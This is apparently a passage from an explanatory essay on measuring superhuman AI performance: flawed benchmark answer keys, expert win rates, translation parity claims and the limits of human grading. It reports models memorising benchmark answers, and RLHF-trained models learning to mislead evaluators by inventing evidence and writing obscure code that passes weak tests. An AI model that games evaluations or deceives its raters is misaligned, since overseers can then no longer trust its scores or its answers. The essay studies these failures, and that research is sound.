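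Reviewers who compare software with clinicians can use a separate tool, QUADAS-C, to judge whether a comparison is biased. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes some of its questions, such as whether both sides read the same cases and whether each worked without seeing the other's answers. These precautions stop one reader from influencing another, but a clinician who trained in the same way as the panel could still independently miss the same 20 scans.

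## What do errors in benchmark answer keys do to top scores?

When two radiologists disagree about a scan, they may never learn who was right. Many benchmarks avoid that difficulty by using problems with a definite answer, such as a physics calculation or a software bug to fix. But people still write the problems and answer keys, and they sometimes get an answer wrong or leave out information the solver needs.

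*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) measured labeling mistakes in ten widely used test sets, most of them collections of images. An algorithm picked out labels that were probably wrong, and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The models ranked in the same order after the researchers removed or corrected these labels.

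If 3.3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect system will score about 96.7%. This matters little while the best systems score 80%, but a lot once they score 95%. Auditors have since found much higher error rates in harder tests.

### Software tests that reject working fixes

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the project's programmers fixed the bug, and it writes its own fix. The grader then runs tests that the programmers wrote for their own fix. These tests are the answer key, and the model never sees them.

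OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests passed only fixes that used particular implementation details. In 26, the tests covered something missing from the description. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

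One problem is to write a program that reads Python's type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of data a function takes. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so many working fixes fail. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three although the description covers only one.

These faults got through an earlier round of checking. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove such faults, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

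### What can a score above 83.6% mean?

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500, so a system that always wrote a working fix but failed all 82 would score 83.6%. The engineers did not examine the other 362 problems, but o3 had solved those consistently, so their tests can't reject working fixes very often. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That is 2.7 points, or about 13 problems, below 83.6%.

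A system can exceed the limit by luck, for example by happening to name its function `get_annotation`. If a good system passed one in ten of the 82 faulty problems this way, it would gain about 8 problems and score about 85%. To score 90%, it would have to pass at least 32 of them, and to score 95%, at least 57. With one-in-ten luck it would almost never pass 32, so a system that scores 90% or more has almost certainly either inferred what the tests required, perhaps from the rest of the project's code, or seen the answers before.

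OpenAI found evidence that models had seen answers. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require `edit_only`, a setting in the website-building toolkit Django that the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added the setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce the programmers' own fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the problems.

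Two systems can get the same score even if one is better at programming and the other has memorized more answers. Suppose that each passes 404 of the 500 problems, a score of 80.8%. If the first passes none of the faulty problems, it has solved 404 of the 418 others, or 96.7%. If the second passes 31 faulty problems because it has memorized their answers, it has solved only 373 of the others, or 89.2%.

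OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Tests that are too strict and too weak

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the project's code then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

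If all 249 broken tasks were impossible to pass, no system could score above 65.9%. A system that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, and the benchmark has only 482 sound ones, so the system must have passed at least 105 broken tasks.

Weak tests explain some of these passes. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the system passed all of these, it would reach only 551 tasks, or 75.4%. The remaining 36 or more passes must come from tasks with other faults, such as tests that were too strict or instructions that were vague or misleading. Some of these tasks were probably difficult rather than impossible to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had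 already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Tests that are too strict lower a good system's score, and tests that are too weak raise a careless system's score, so nobody can tell whether 80.3% is too high or too low without checking the individual tasks.

### Errors in the hardest questions

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that often take a specialist hours or days to solve. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed them for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI later arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.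 According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

The gap between 5% and 42% is large, even if the two reviews counted different things as errors. One likely reason is that a reviewer reading the author's solution can miss a mistake that someone solving the problem from scratch would notice by getting a different answer. Solving a FrontierMath problem from scratch takes a mathematician far longer than reading a solution.

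According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution in full if it would take more than five minutes. After releasing the exam, the organisers paid for reports of errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions completely.

Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research laboratory, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were probably wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with subject experts and language models. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong.

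If the overall gain came almost entirely from questions with a wrong statement or answer, those questions made up between about a sixth and a third of the test. Many of the 1,143 repairs may therefore have changed only the worked solution, which does not affect the score. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops its Qwen language models, so they have some interest in how models score.

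Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, and the grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physicists reviewed these 98 questions and blamed the question or its key for 86, the grader for 4 and the model for 8. Dropping the 86 faulty questions raised the model's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because it was calculated over 116 questions instead of 202, while the average number of correct answers per attempt fell from about 96 to about 91.

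GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with four options each, has a cleaner key. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant fields score 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later called flawed. Most developers use only its Diamond subset, 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts rechecked this subset and marked 7 questions unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. One of the original experts had already expressed doubt about several of these.

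If all 7 answers are wrong, a perfect system would score 191 of 198. In September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of Vals AI, which tests models, with 95.45%, or 189 of 198. GPT-5.6 Sol was a quarter of a percentage point behind, or half a question. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

The table compares the audits. Its fourth column shows the score a solver would get by answering every sound item correctly and failing every flawed one.

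| Test | Items | Flawed items | Limit for a perfect solver | High score on the original key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 249 | 65.9% | 80.3% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 128 | 57.3% | 50% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 19 | 62% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only physics | 202 | 86 | 57.4% | 47.3% |
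| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7 | 96.5% | 95.45% |

The limits on FrontierMath scores are rough because some of the errors may not have changed the answer. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the uncorrected problems. A reader who saw 50% would have assumed that half of the test remained to be solved, but it may have been impossible for anyone to earn credit on most of that half.

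Errors in an answer key lower human scores too, so a system can still show that it is better than people. GPQA's experts scored 65% on the full set, and a 30-point lead over them is too large for a few errors in the key to explain. But the Diamond subset has no fair expert baseline, because the experts who validated its questions score 100% by construction.

### Do the errors change who comes first?

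Errors in answer keys usually lower top scores without changing the rankings much. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, says that scores rose after the corrections and rankings stayed broadly similar. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve models on medical questions. Removing 125 questions with doubtful keys raised every model's score by two to three points, and the only models to change order were two DeepSeek models that had been tied.

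When a question has many possible answers and its key is wrong, almost no system is marked correct, so the question adds almost nothing to the gap between two systems. The gap on the whole test is therefore about the gap on the sound questions multiplied by their share of the test. Ansari and colleagues' physics results fit this closely. Claude Fable 5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 10.8 points on the 116 sound questions. Multiplying by 116/202 predicts a lead of 6.2 points on the original test, and the actual lead was 6.1.

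Rankings are less reliable when the fault affects some systems more than others. On PHYBench, a set of physics problems, GPT-5.6-Sol came last of three leading models with 26.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 46.5%. After the researchers removed the faulty questions and replaced the grading program, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.9%. Most of GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent failures had been correct answers in forms that the old program did not recognise, such as its answer for the rope tension.

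### How strong systems expose errors

Auditors often find errors by looking at questions that nearly every system gets "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave language models statistics exams and rechecked the key wherever at most one model had matched it. This turned up two wrong answers in the key to the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. One question asked which sampling methods three examples used, and the key swapped the first two. The other questions that nearly all the models missed were hard, or depended on an image or on another question that the models could not see.

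Agreement among systems is useful evidence because unrelated mistakes should scatter. If twelve systems make such mistakes on a question with four options, their answers should be spread over the three wrong ones. When eight or more choose the same option, it is probably either the right answer or a mistake with a common cause.

The medical study gives an idea of how often the key is wrong, and how often the models are, when they agree on a different answer. The auditor was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw each question and its key but not the other models' answers, and chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer was then told to defend the key, and the researchers counted the key as doubtful only if this reviewer also rejected it. On 94 questions, all twelve models had missed the published answer and at least eight had agreed on another. The researchers counted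 the key as doubtful for 59 of these, and for 45 of the 59 the reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared one. The reviewer therefore preferred the models' answer to the key on about half of the 94 questions.

A model that audits other models may share their misconceptions, and the researchers have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's characteristics from the pattern of answers. A question looks suspicious if weak models answer it almost at random while strong ones converge on an option the key marks wrong. The method flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. The researchers had treated all of GPQA's keys as correct because only specialists could judge them, and they note that the question writers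 designed the wrong options to look plausible. Without a specialist, the pattern can't show whether the key is wrong or the strong models chose a plausible wrong answer.

Auditors who recheck only the answers marked wrong will miss any errors that a system shares with the key. Ansari and colleagues avoided this by having experts review all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and similar materials. They found faults in 30 of the questions.

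### Why these keys can be repaired

One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns the angles between four stars, as seen by two observers moving relative to each other. The task is to find the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the answer key gives −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. A reviewer found that the question writer's algebra was right but the final arithmetic was wrong. The correct answer is 2 − √2, which GPT-5.6-Sol had given.

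The reviewer could settle this without being a better physicist than the author, and the author could check the correction in a minute. Pathologists who disagree about whether cells are atypical have no such calculation to check, and if they ask more pathologists, the answer will still be an opinion.

Many faulty questions need new wording as well as a new answer. One CritPt question didn't specify which of two spin conventions to use, so the expert added the formula for the energy to give the question a single answer. Experts repaired 29 of the 30 faulty CMT-Benchmark questions, sometimes by stating a missing assumption. Ambiguity was also the main problem in the medical study. Of the 445 questions on which its four leading models disagreed, 60 had doubtful keys. The auditor rated 39 of these as ambiguous or flawed, 15 as having an equally defensible alternative, 4 as wrong and 2 as outdated.

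Deciding whether a question is faulty also takes judgement. Two physics doctoral students reviewed 196 of the rejected answers in Ansari and colleagues' study and disagreed about why 56 of them were rejected. In 19 of these cases, one blamed the question or its answer key and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each dispute. The reviewers could see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made them more willing to side with the model.

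Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, more than a quarter of the total, because experts still disagreed or because the answer depended on unusual assumptions, outside references or specialist knowledge that the team lacked. A system that disagrees with the key on one of these questions may well be right.

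## Can experts recognise work that is better than their own?

An auditor can recalculate the answer to a physics question, but a sales plan or a translation has no single right version. To test systems on such work, developers ask experts to rate it, or to pick the better of two pieces without knowing who made them. The share of comparisons that a system wins is its *win rate*.

This method has no answer key, so Soboroff's limit does not apply. A system that does better work than every expert could in principle win every comparison, but graders can reward only the differences they notice.

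### How a win rate can stop rising

Suppose an expert compares pairs of reports on the same subject. She can spot some mistakes, such as a missing table, but not others, such as an error in a formula she has no time to check. She prefers the report without a visible mistake, and picks at random if both reports have one or neither does.

If v is the share of the system's reports with a visible mistake, w is the same share for its opponent, and the mistakes are independent, the system's win rate is

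1/2 + (w − v)/2

Hidden mistakes do not appear in the formula. The table compares five versions of a system with a human who makes a visible mistake in 20% of reports and a hidden one in 30%.

| Version | Reports with a visible mistake | Reports with a hidden mistake | Win rate against the human | Win rate against the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20% | |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
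| 3 | 10% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 50% |

Version 5 makes no mistakes, but the grader cannot tell whether its reports are more accurate than version 4's. If she breaks ties by layout and version 4 has the nicer one, version 5 loses every comparison between them.

Version 3 wins 55% of its comparisons with the human although it makes more hidden mistakes. If the hidden mistakes are the most harmful ones, a client would be better off with the human. So a win rate above 50% doesn't show that a system is superhuman unless the graders can see the mistakes that matter.

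### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to compare AI systems with professionals on ordinary office work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of finished work, some by people and some by models. Each comparison took more than an hour.

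Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. On the same measure, CoinGeek reports 38.8% for OpenAI's own GPT-5, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports 13.7% for GPT-4o, which is about 15 months older than GPT-5.

These figures count ties as successes, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model equals the professionals. A model whose work graders couldn't tell from a person's would score 100% if they called every pair a tie, and about 50% if they always picked a winner.

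The scores date from September 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 flagship model, gives no GDPval score among its many results. Artificial Analysis (2026) still runs new models on the tasks and found that Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 took 60, but turn counts measure effort rather than quality.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between graders by scoring each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, then subtracting the gap between two graders' scores from 1. Average agreement was 70.8%, well above the 50% expected if both graders tossed coins. Ignoring ties, graders would agree this often if each picked the majority's favourite about 82% of the time. But graders can agree because they both like tidy slides as well as because they noticed the same error.

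Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. They agree less as models improve. This may be because the remaining differences are harder to see, or because the two pieces of work are equally good.

Appearance affected the verdicts too. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Clients do care how slides look, so Claude's lead may have been deserved. But a grader who notices a bad layout at once may never find a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work, partly by looking at its files as images, the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also asked for correct content, so the gain can't all be attributed to appearance.

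The comparisons were not perfectly blind, either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok, made by xAI, sometimes called itself Grok.

Patwardhan and colleagues list "No 'upper limit'" among GDPval's advantages, because they could replace the human professional with stronger and stronger models and keep comparing. The comparisons would still be limited by the grader's ability to judge the work. In the example, replacing the human with version 4 gives version 5 a win rate of 50%, and nobody would learn that version 5 had stopped making mistakes.

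### Better judges see a wider gap

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) claims that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. It defines parity as having no statistically significant difference between the quality scores that people give to machine and human translations. This definition favours the machine when the judges are poor, because a judge who scores at random will find no difference between any two translators. A small test may also miss a real difference.

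Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, re-examined Microsoft's claim that its Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators. The machine scored higher on the part of the test set that had originally been written in English and then translated into Chinese. On sentences first written in Chinese, human translations were significantly better, both in the new evaluation and in Microsoft's own data. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and saw a wider gap between human and machine translations.

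In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) found that raters preferred human translations more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. A translator may have to choose between "he" and "she" based on an earlier paragraph, and a rater who sees only one sentence can't tell whether the choice is right.

Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked professional translators to mark the errors in full documents from a 2020 translation contest. The professionals ranked the systems very differently from the crowd workers who had judged the same translations for the contest, and clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones.

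Weak human work can also lead to a false claim of parity between humans and machines. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2018 contest in which an English-to-Czech system significantly outscored the human translation. The organisers warned against interpreting this as parity, and had received several reports of badly formed human translations.

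Scoring against an answer key can still depend on human ratings. In one part of the 2019 contest, judges scored each German-to-English translation with a human reference translation in front of them. The reference could not be scored against itself, so a second human translation served as the human entry. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, points out that judges may have marked down this second translation for differing from the reference, which could have helped the best machine to match it.

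Programs now also judge translations, and researchers rate these programs by how closely their scores match those of human experts. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked human annotators alongside the programs and found that the best programs often placed level with them or higher. They advise caution, which is justified because the experts' scores are the answer key. A program can therefore beat an individual annotator by predicting the typical expert's opinion, just as systems have scored above the human agreement rate. The result makes such programs a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but it does not show that they would recognise when a translation is better than the experts could appreciate.

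### Graders who know how the case ended

In medicine, graders can sometimes recognise an answer better than their own, because by the time they grade it they know more than anyone did when the patient arrived. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) used this hindsight to test o1, an OpenAI model, at a Boston hospital in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

The researchers took emergency patients' records as they stood at triage (when a nurse decides how urgent the case is), at examination by the emergency physician, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. From the notes available at each point, o1 and two internal medicine physicians each listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians had already read every patient's complete record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They scored each list from 0 to 5 for how close it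 came to that diagnosis.

To hide the source of each list, a program spelled out abbreviations and put every list in the same format, with at most five diagnoses. When asked whether a list came from a person or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

*Science* published the study in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The title and abstract no longer include the word "superhuman". The final version covers 76 patients, and the table gives the share of lists that included the right diagnosis or something very close.

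| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The two graders gave a list the same score only 54% of the time before they discussed their differences. But random grading errors under blind conditions mostly shrink the gap between contestants, as random errors in an answer key do, so the lead at triage, 9 patients over one physician and 13 over the other, is probably real.

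Some biases could remain despite the blinding. A list of five diagnoses has more chances to include the right one than a list of two, so a contestant who writes long lists has an advantage. The graders also know only what is in the record, so if the hospital's doctors misdiagnosed a patient and nobody found out, a system that suspected the correct diagnosis at triage would score badly.

The study compared the system with two individual internists, who read notes and never met the patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He wrote that the press release was too optimistic in saying the system had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, because the task was to suggest diagnoses as a second opinion and did not involve managing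 patients in real time.

The study's other experiments give weaker support to a superhuman claim. In one, the model answered questions about how to treat five patients and scored a median of 89%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference tools. Physicians graded the model's answers against a list of points drawn up by experts, while the comparison physicians' scores came from an earlier study. Such a list rewards mentioning many things, which is easy for a language model but takes a busy doctor a good deal of typing. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the paper, allenlimd argues that the gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority". On six older diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and the physicians 74%, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).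 The preprint had nevertheless claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment".

### Winning approval without being right

The graders in Boston did not train o1, but developers often train models on human ratings through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't see a certain kind of mistake, this training doesn't discourage it.

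In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects raters' judgements, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether an answer was right and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

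For the questions, the researchers trained one model on ratings of similar answers and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human ratings of the programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

| Training | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
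|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, evaluators did worse than chance. They accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The models had learned to quote selectively, invent supporting evidence and write programs that were hard to read but passed simple tests.

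The experiment shows what happens when raters have too little time for the task, which is common in commercial rating work, so it doesn't establish that people can't judge such answers at all. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and an ordinary reader gets through perhaps a fifth of that in three minutes. The right answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The experiment also used small models, with about seven billion parameters, and the effects may differ considerably in size for current ones.

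### Spotting bad work is easier

Experts judge a system's work much better when it is plainly worse than their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model time and powerful processors for each question. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

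The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both were confident in their judgements. The agent had done all of the engineering, but it dropped its best ideas after small, badly designed experiments. One reviewer called its choices "bizarre", and the other criticised the "huge leap" from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

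The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have biased the reviewers. This hardly matters here, because anyone could check many of the faults. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15.

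The same design would be much less convincing if an agent had written a better paper than the researchers did. A reviewer can reject a paper after finding one fatal flaw, but to recognise that it is better than her own, she has to rule out such flaws and accept that an approach she didn't choose was the right one. Her familiarity with the question helps her find flaws but may make it harder for her to accept a different approach.

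Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some evidence of how hard it is to rank good work. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of submissions, these figures imply that a rejected paper has a five-in-six chance of being rejected again, while an accepted paper has only an even chance of being accepted again. Part of this difference arises because committees reject most papers, but acceptance by one committee is still weak evidence that a paper is among the best.

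### Does human judgement set a ceiling?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, object more broadly to training systems on what they call human prejudgement. This means that an expert decides whether an action is good before seeing its consequences. If a strategy is better than the expert realises, the system gets no reward for finding it. Silver and Sutton conclude that this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, and that systems should learn instead from signals in the world, such as a patient's resting heart rate.

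The example of the five versions partly supports this. A system trained to win the grader's comparisons would improve until it reached version 4, but training would not push it on to version 5. Training could even make version 5 worse. Suppose version 5 uses a correct but unfamiliar method in 30% of its reports, and the grader mistakes the method for an error. Its win rate against version 4 would fall to 35%, so training would teach it to abandon the method. AlphaGo played its famous move 37 after being trained to win games. If experts had scored its moves one at a time instead, they might well have trained it not to play that move.

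Human grading limits a system less than the phrase "human prejudgement" suggests. Version 4 makes no visible mistakes, while the human expert makes one in every five reports. The grader could reward this improvement because recognising a good report takes less skill than writing one. GDPval's graders took about an hour to judge work that takes seven hours to produce. A system that learns from their verdicts could therefore become superhuman at everything they can check, and would stop improving only where they can't check its work.

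Wen and colleagues' results suggest that "ceiling" is also too reassuring a word. After their models had learned what the evaluators could recognise, approval kept rising while accuracy stayed flat, so a developer watching the ratings would have seen steady progress.

Silver and Sutton allow an exception for people who report what happened to them. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. The exception is reasonable for taste but works less well for drugs, because a patient who feels better after taking one cannot know whether it was responsible.

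Their list of signals from the world also includes "likes" and exam results. A like records approval, so a flattering assistant can earn many of them. An exam result depends on an answer key that somebody wrote. Whether a signal comes from the environment therefore matters less than whether a system could improve it by fooling someone, which is easier with likes than with a patient's blood pressure.

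### Can time, critics or debate help the judge?

If graders are limited by what they can see, helping them see more should raise that limit. The simplest way is to give them more time. This probably works well for mistakes that anybody could find by checking, since people without a time limit had answered Wen and colleagues' questions correctly. Full tests also exposed programs that had passed the evaluators' simple tests, and FrontierMath's long reviews found far more errors than its early ones. More time helps less when graders have different preferences. GDPval's graders had more than an hour for each comparison and still agreed only 71% of the time.

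A critic, a program that points out faults to the grader, can also help. In the example, suppose a critic finds half of the hidden mistakes and the grader can confirm each one. Version 4 then has a visible mistake in 15% of its reports, and version 5 beats it 57.5% of the time instead of 50%. A critic that flags faults equally in every report would leave the win rate at 50%.

In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents sent drafts to several AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The final AI review of one paper called its main test cases hand-picked, and the human expert later wrote that they "appear hand-picked". But the AI reviewers listed the fatal flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike, mostly by adding caveats. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much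 weight.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it never saw a good paper, so we can't tell whether it was discerning or would have rejected any paper. If it would have rejected any paper, it would be useless for recognising work better than an expert's.

A critic may also share the system's blind spots, making it less reliable when it grades systems like itself. OpenAI trained an automatic grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, that agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, close to the 70.8% agreement between human graders. It agreed with people less often when it graded strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own answers.

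In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. Ideally, each system exposes the other's mistakes, including those the judge would have missed. If version 4's report contains a faulty formula, version 5 can point to the line, and the grader has to check one formula instead of the whole report. A debater could likewise have shown Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had the passage in front of them, that a quotation was invented.

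Debate depends on the judge being able to settle a point once someone has raised it. Version 4 can also accuse version 5 of an error it didn't make, and if the judge can't follow the formula, she can only go by what the two debaters tell her. The more persuasive one then wins, and a system trained on such debates would learn to persuade. I expect debate to help with a long contract or a computer program, where each disputed point is easy to check, and to do little for pathologists who disagree about whether cells are atypical.

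Neither GDPval nor the experiment on AI research included work that the researchers independently knew to be better than the experts' own, so neither shows whether a critic, a debate or an extra hour lets experts recognise such work. Researchers could test this with Wen and colleagues' design, using tasks whose answers they know and the judges don't, and models they have trained to be right more often than the judges. They could then give help to only some of the judges and see whether those judges' approval follows accuracy more closely than the others' does.

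## Can more labellers or better statistics remove the limit?

The usual remedy for an unreliable answer key is to ask more people and take a vote. Suppose five labellers each independently misjudge 10% of yes/no items. Their majority vote is wrong only when at least three misjudge the same item, which should happen on about 0.9% of items. A perfect system would score about 99% against that vote, compared with 90% against a single labeller.

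Now suppose that 5% of the items are misleading, such as images in which dust on the camera lens looks like disease, and that each labeller gets these wrong 90% of the time. If every labeller still misjudges 10% of items overall, they must be wrong on about 5.8% of the ordinary ones. The table shows how often the majority vote is wrong in each case.

| Number of labellers | All errors independent | 5% of items misleading |
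|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

In the last column, the error rate levels off at about 5% as more people vote, because the vote is almost always right about the ordinary items and almost always wrong about the misleading ones. One labeller gets a misleading item right one time in ten, but a five-person vote gets it right less than one time in a hundred.

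A test maker who chose between the two groups of labellers by how often they agree would choose the wrong group. Two labellers with independent errors agree on 82% of items, while two who get the same misleading items wrong agree on 89%.

Extra labellers do remove random noise, and a test may need many of them. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two models on data such as tweets that people had rated for offensiveness. Even five to ten ratings per item were too few to show reliably which model was better. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item on fewer items could give more repeatable results than collecting fewer ratings on each of more items.

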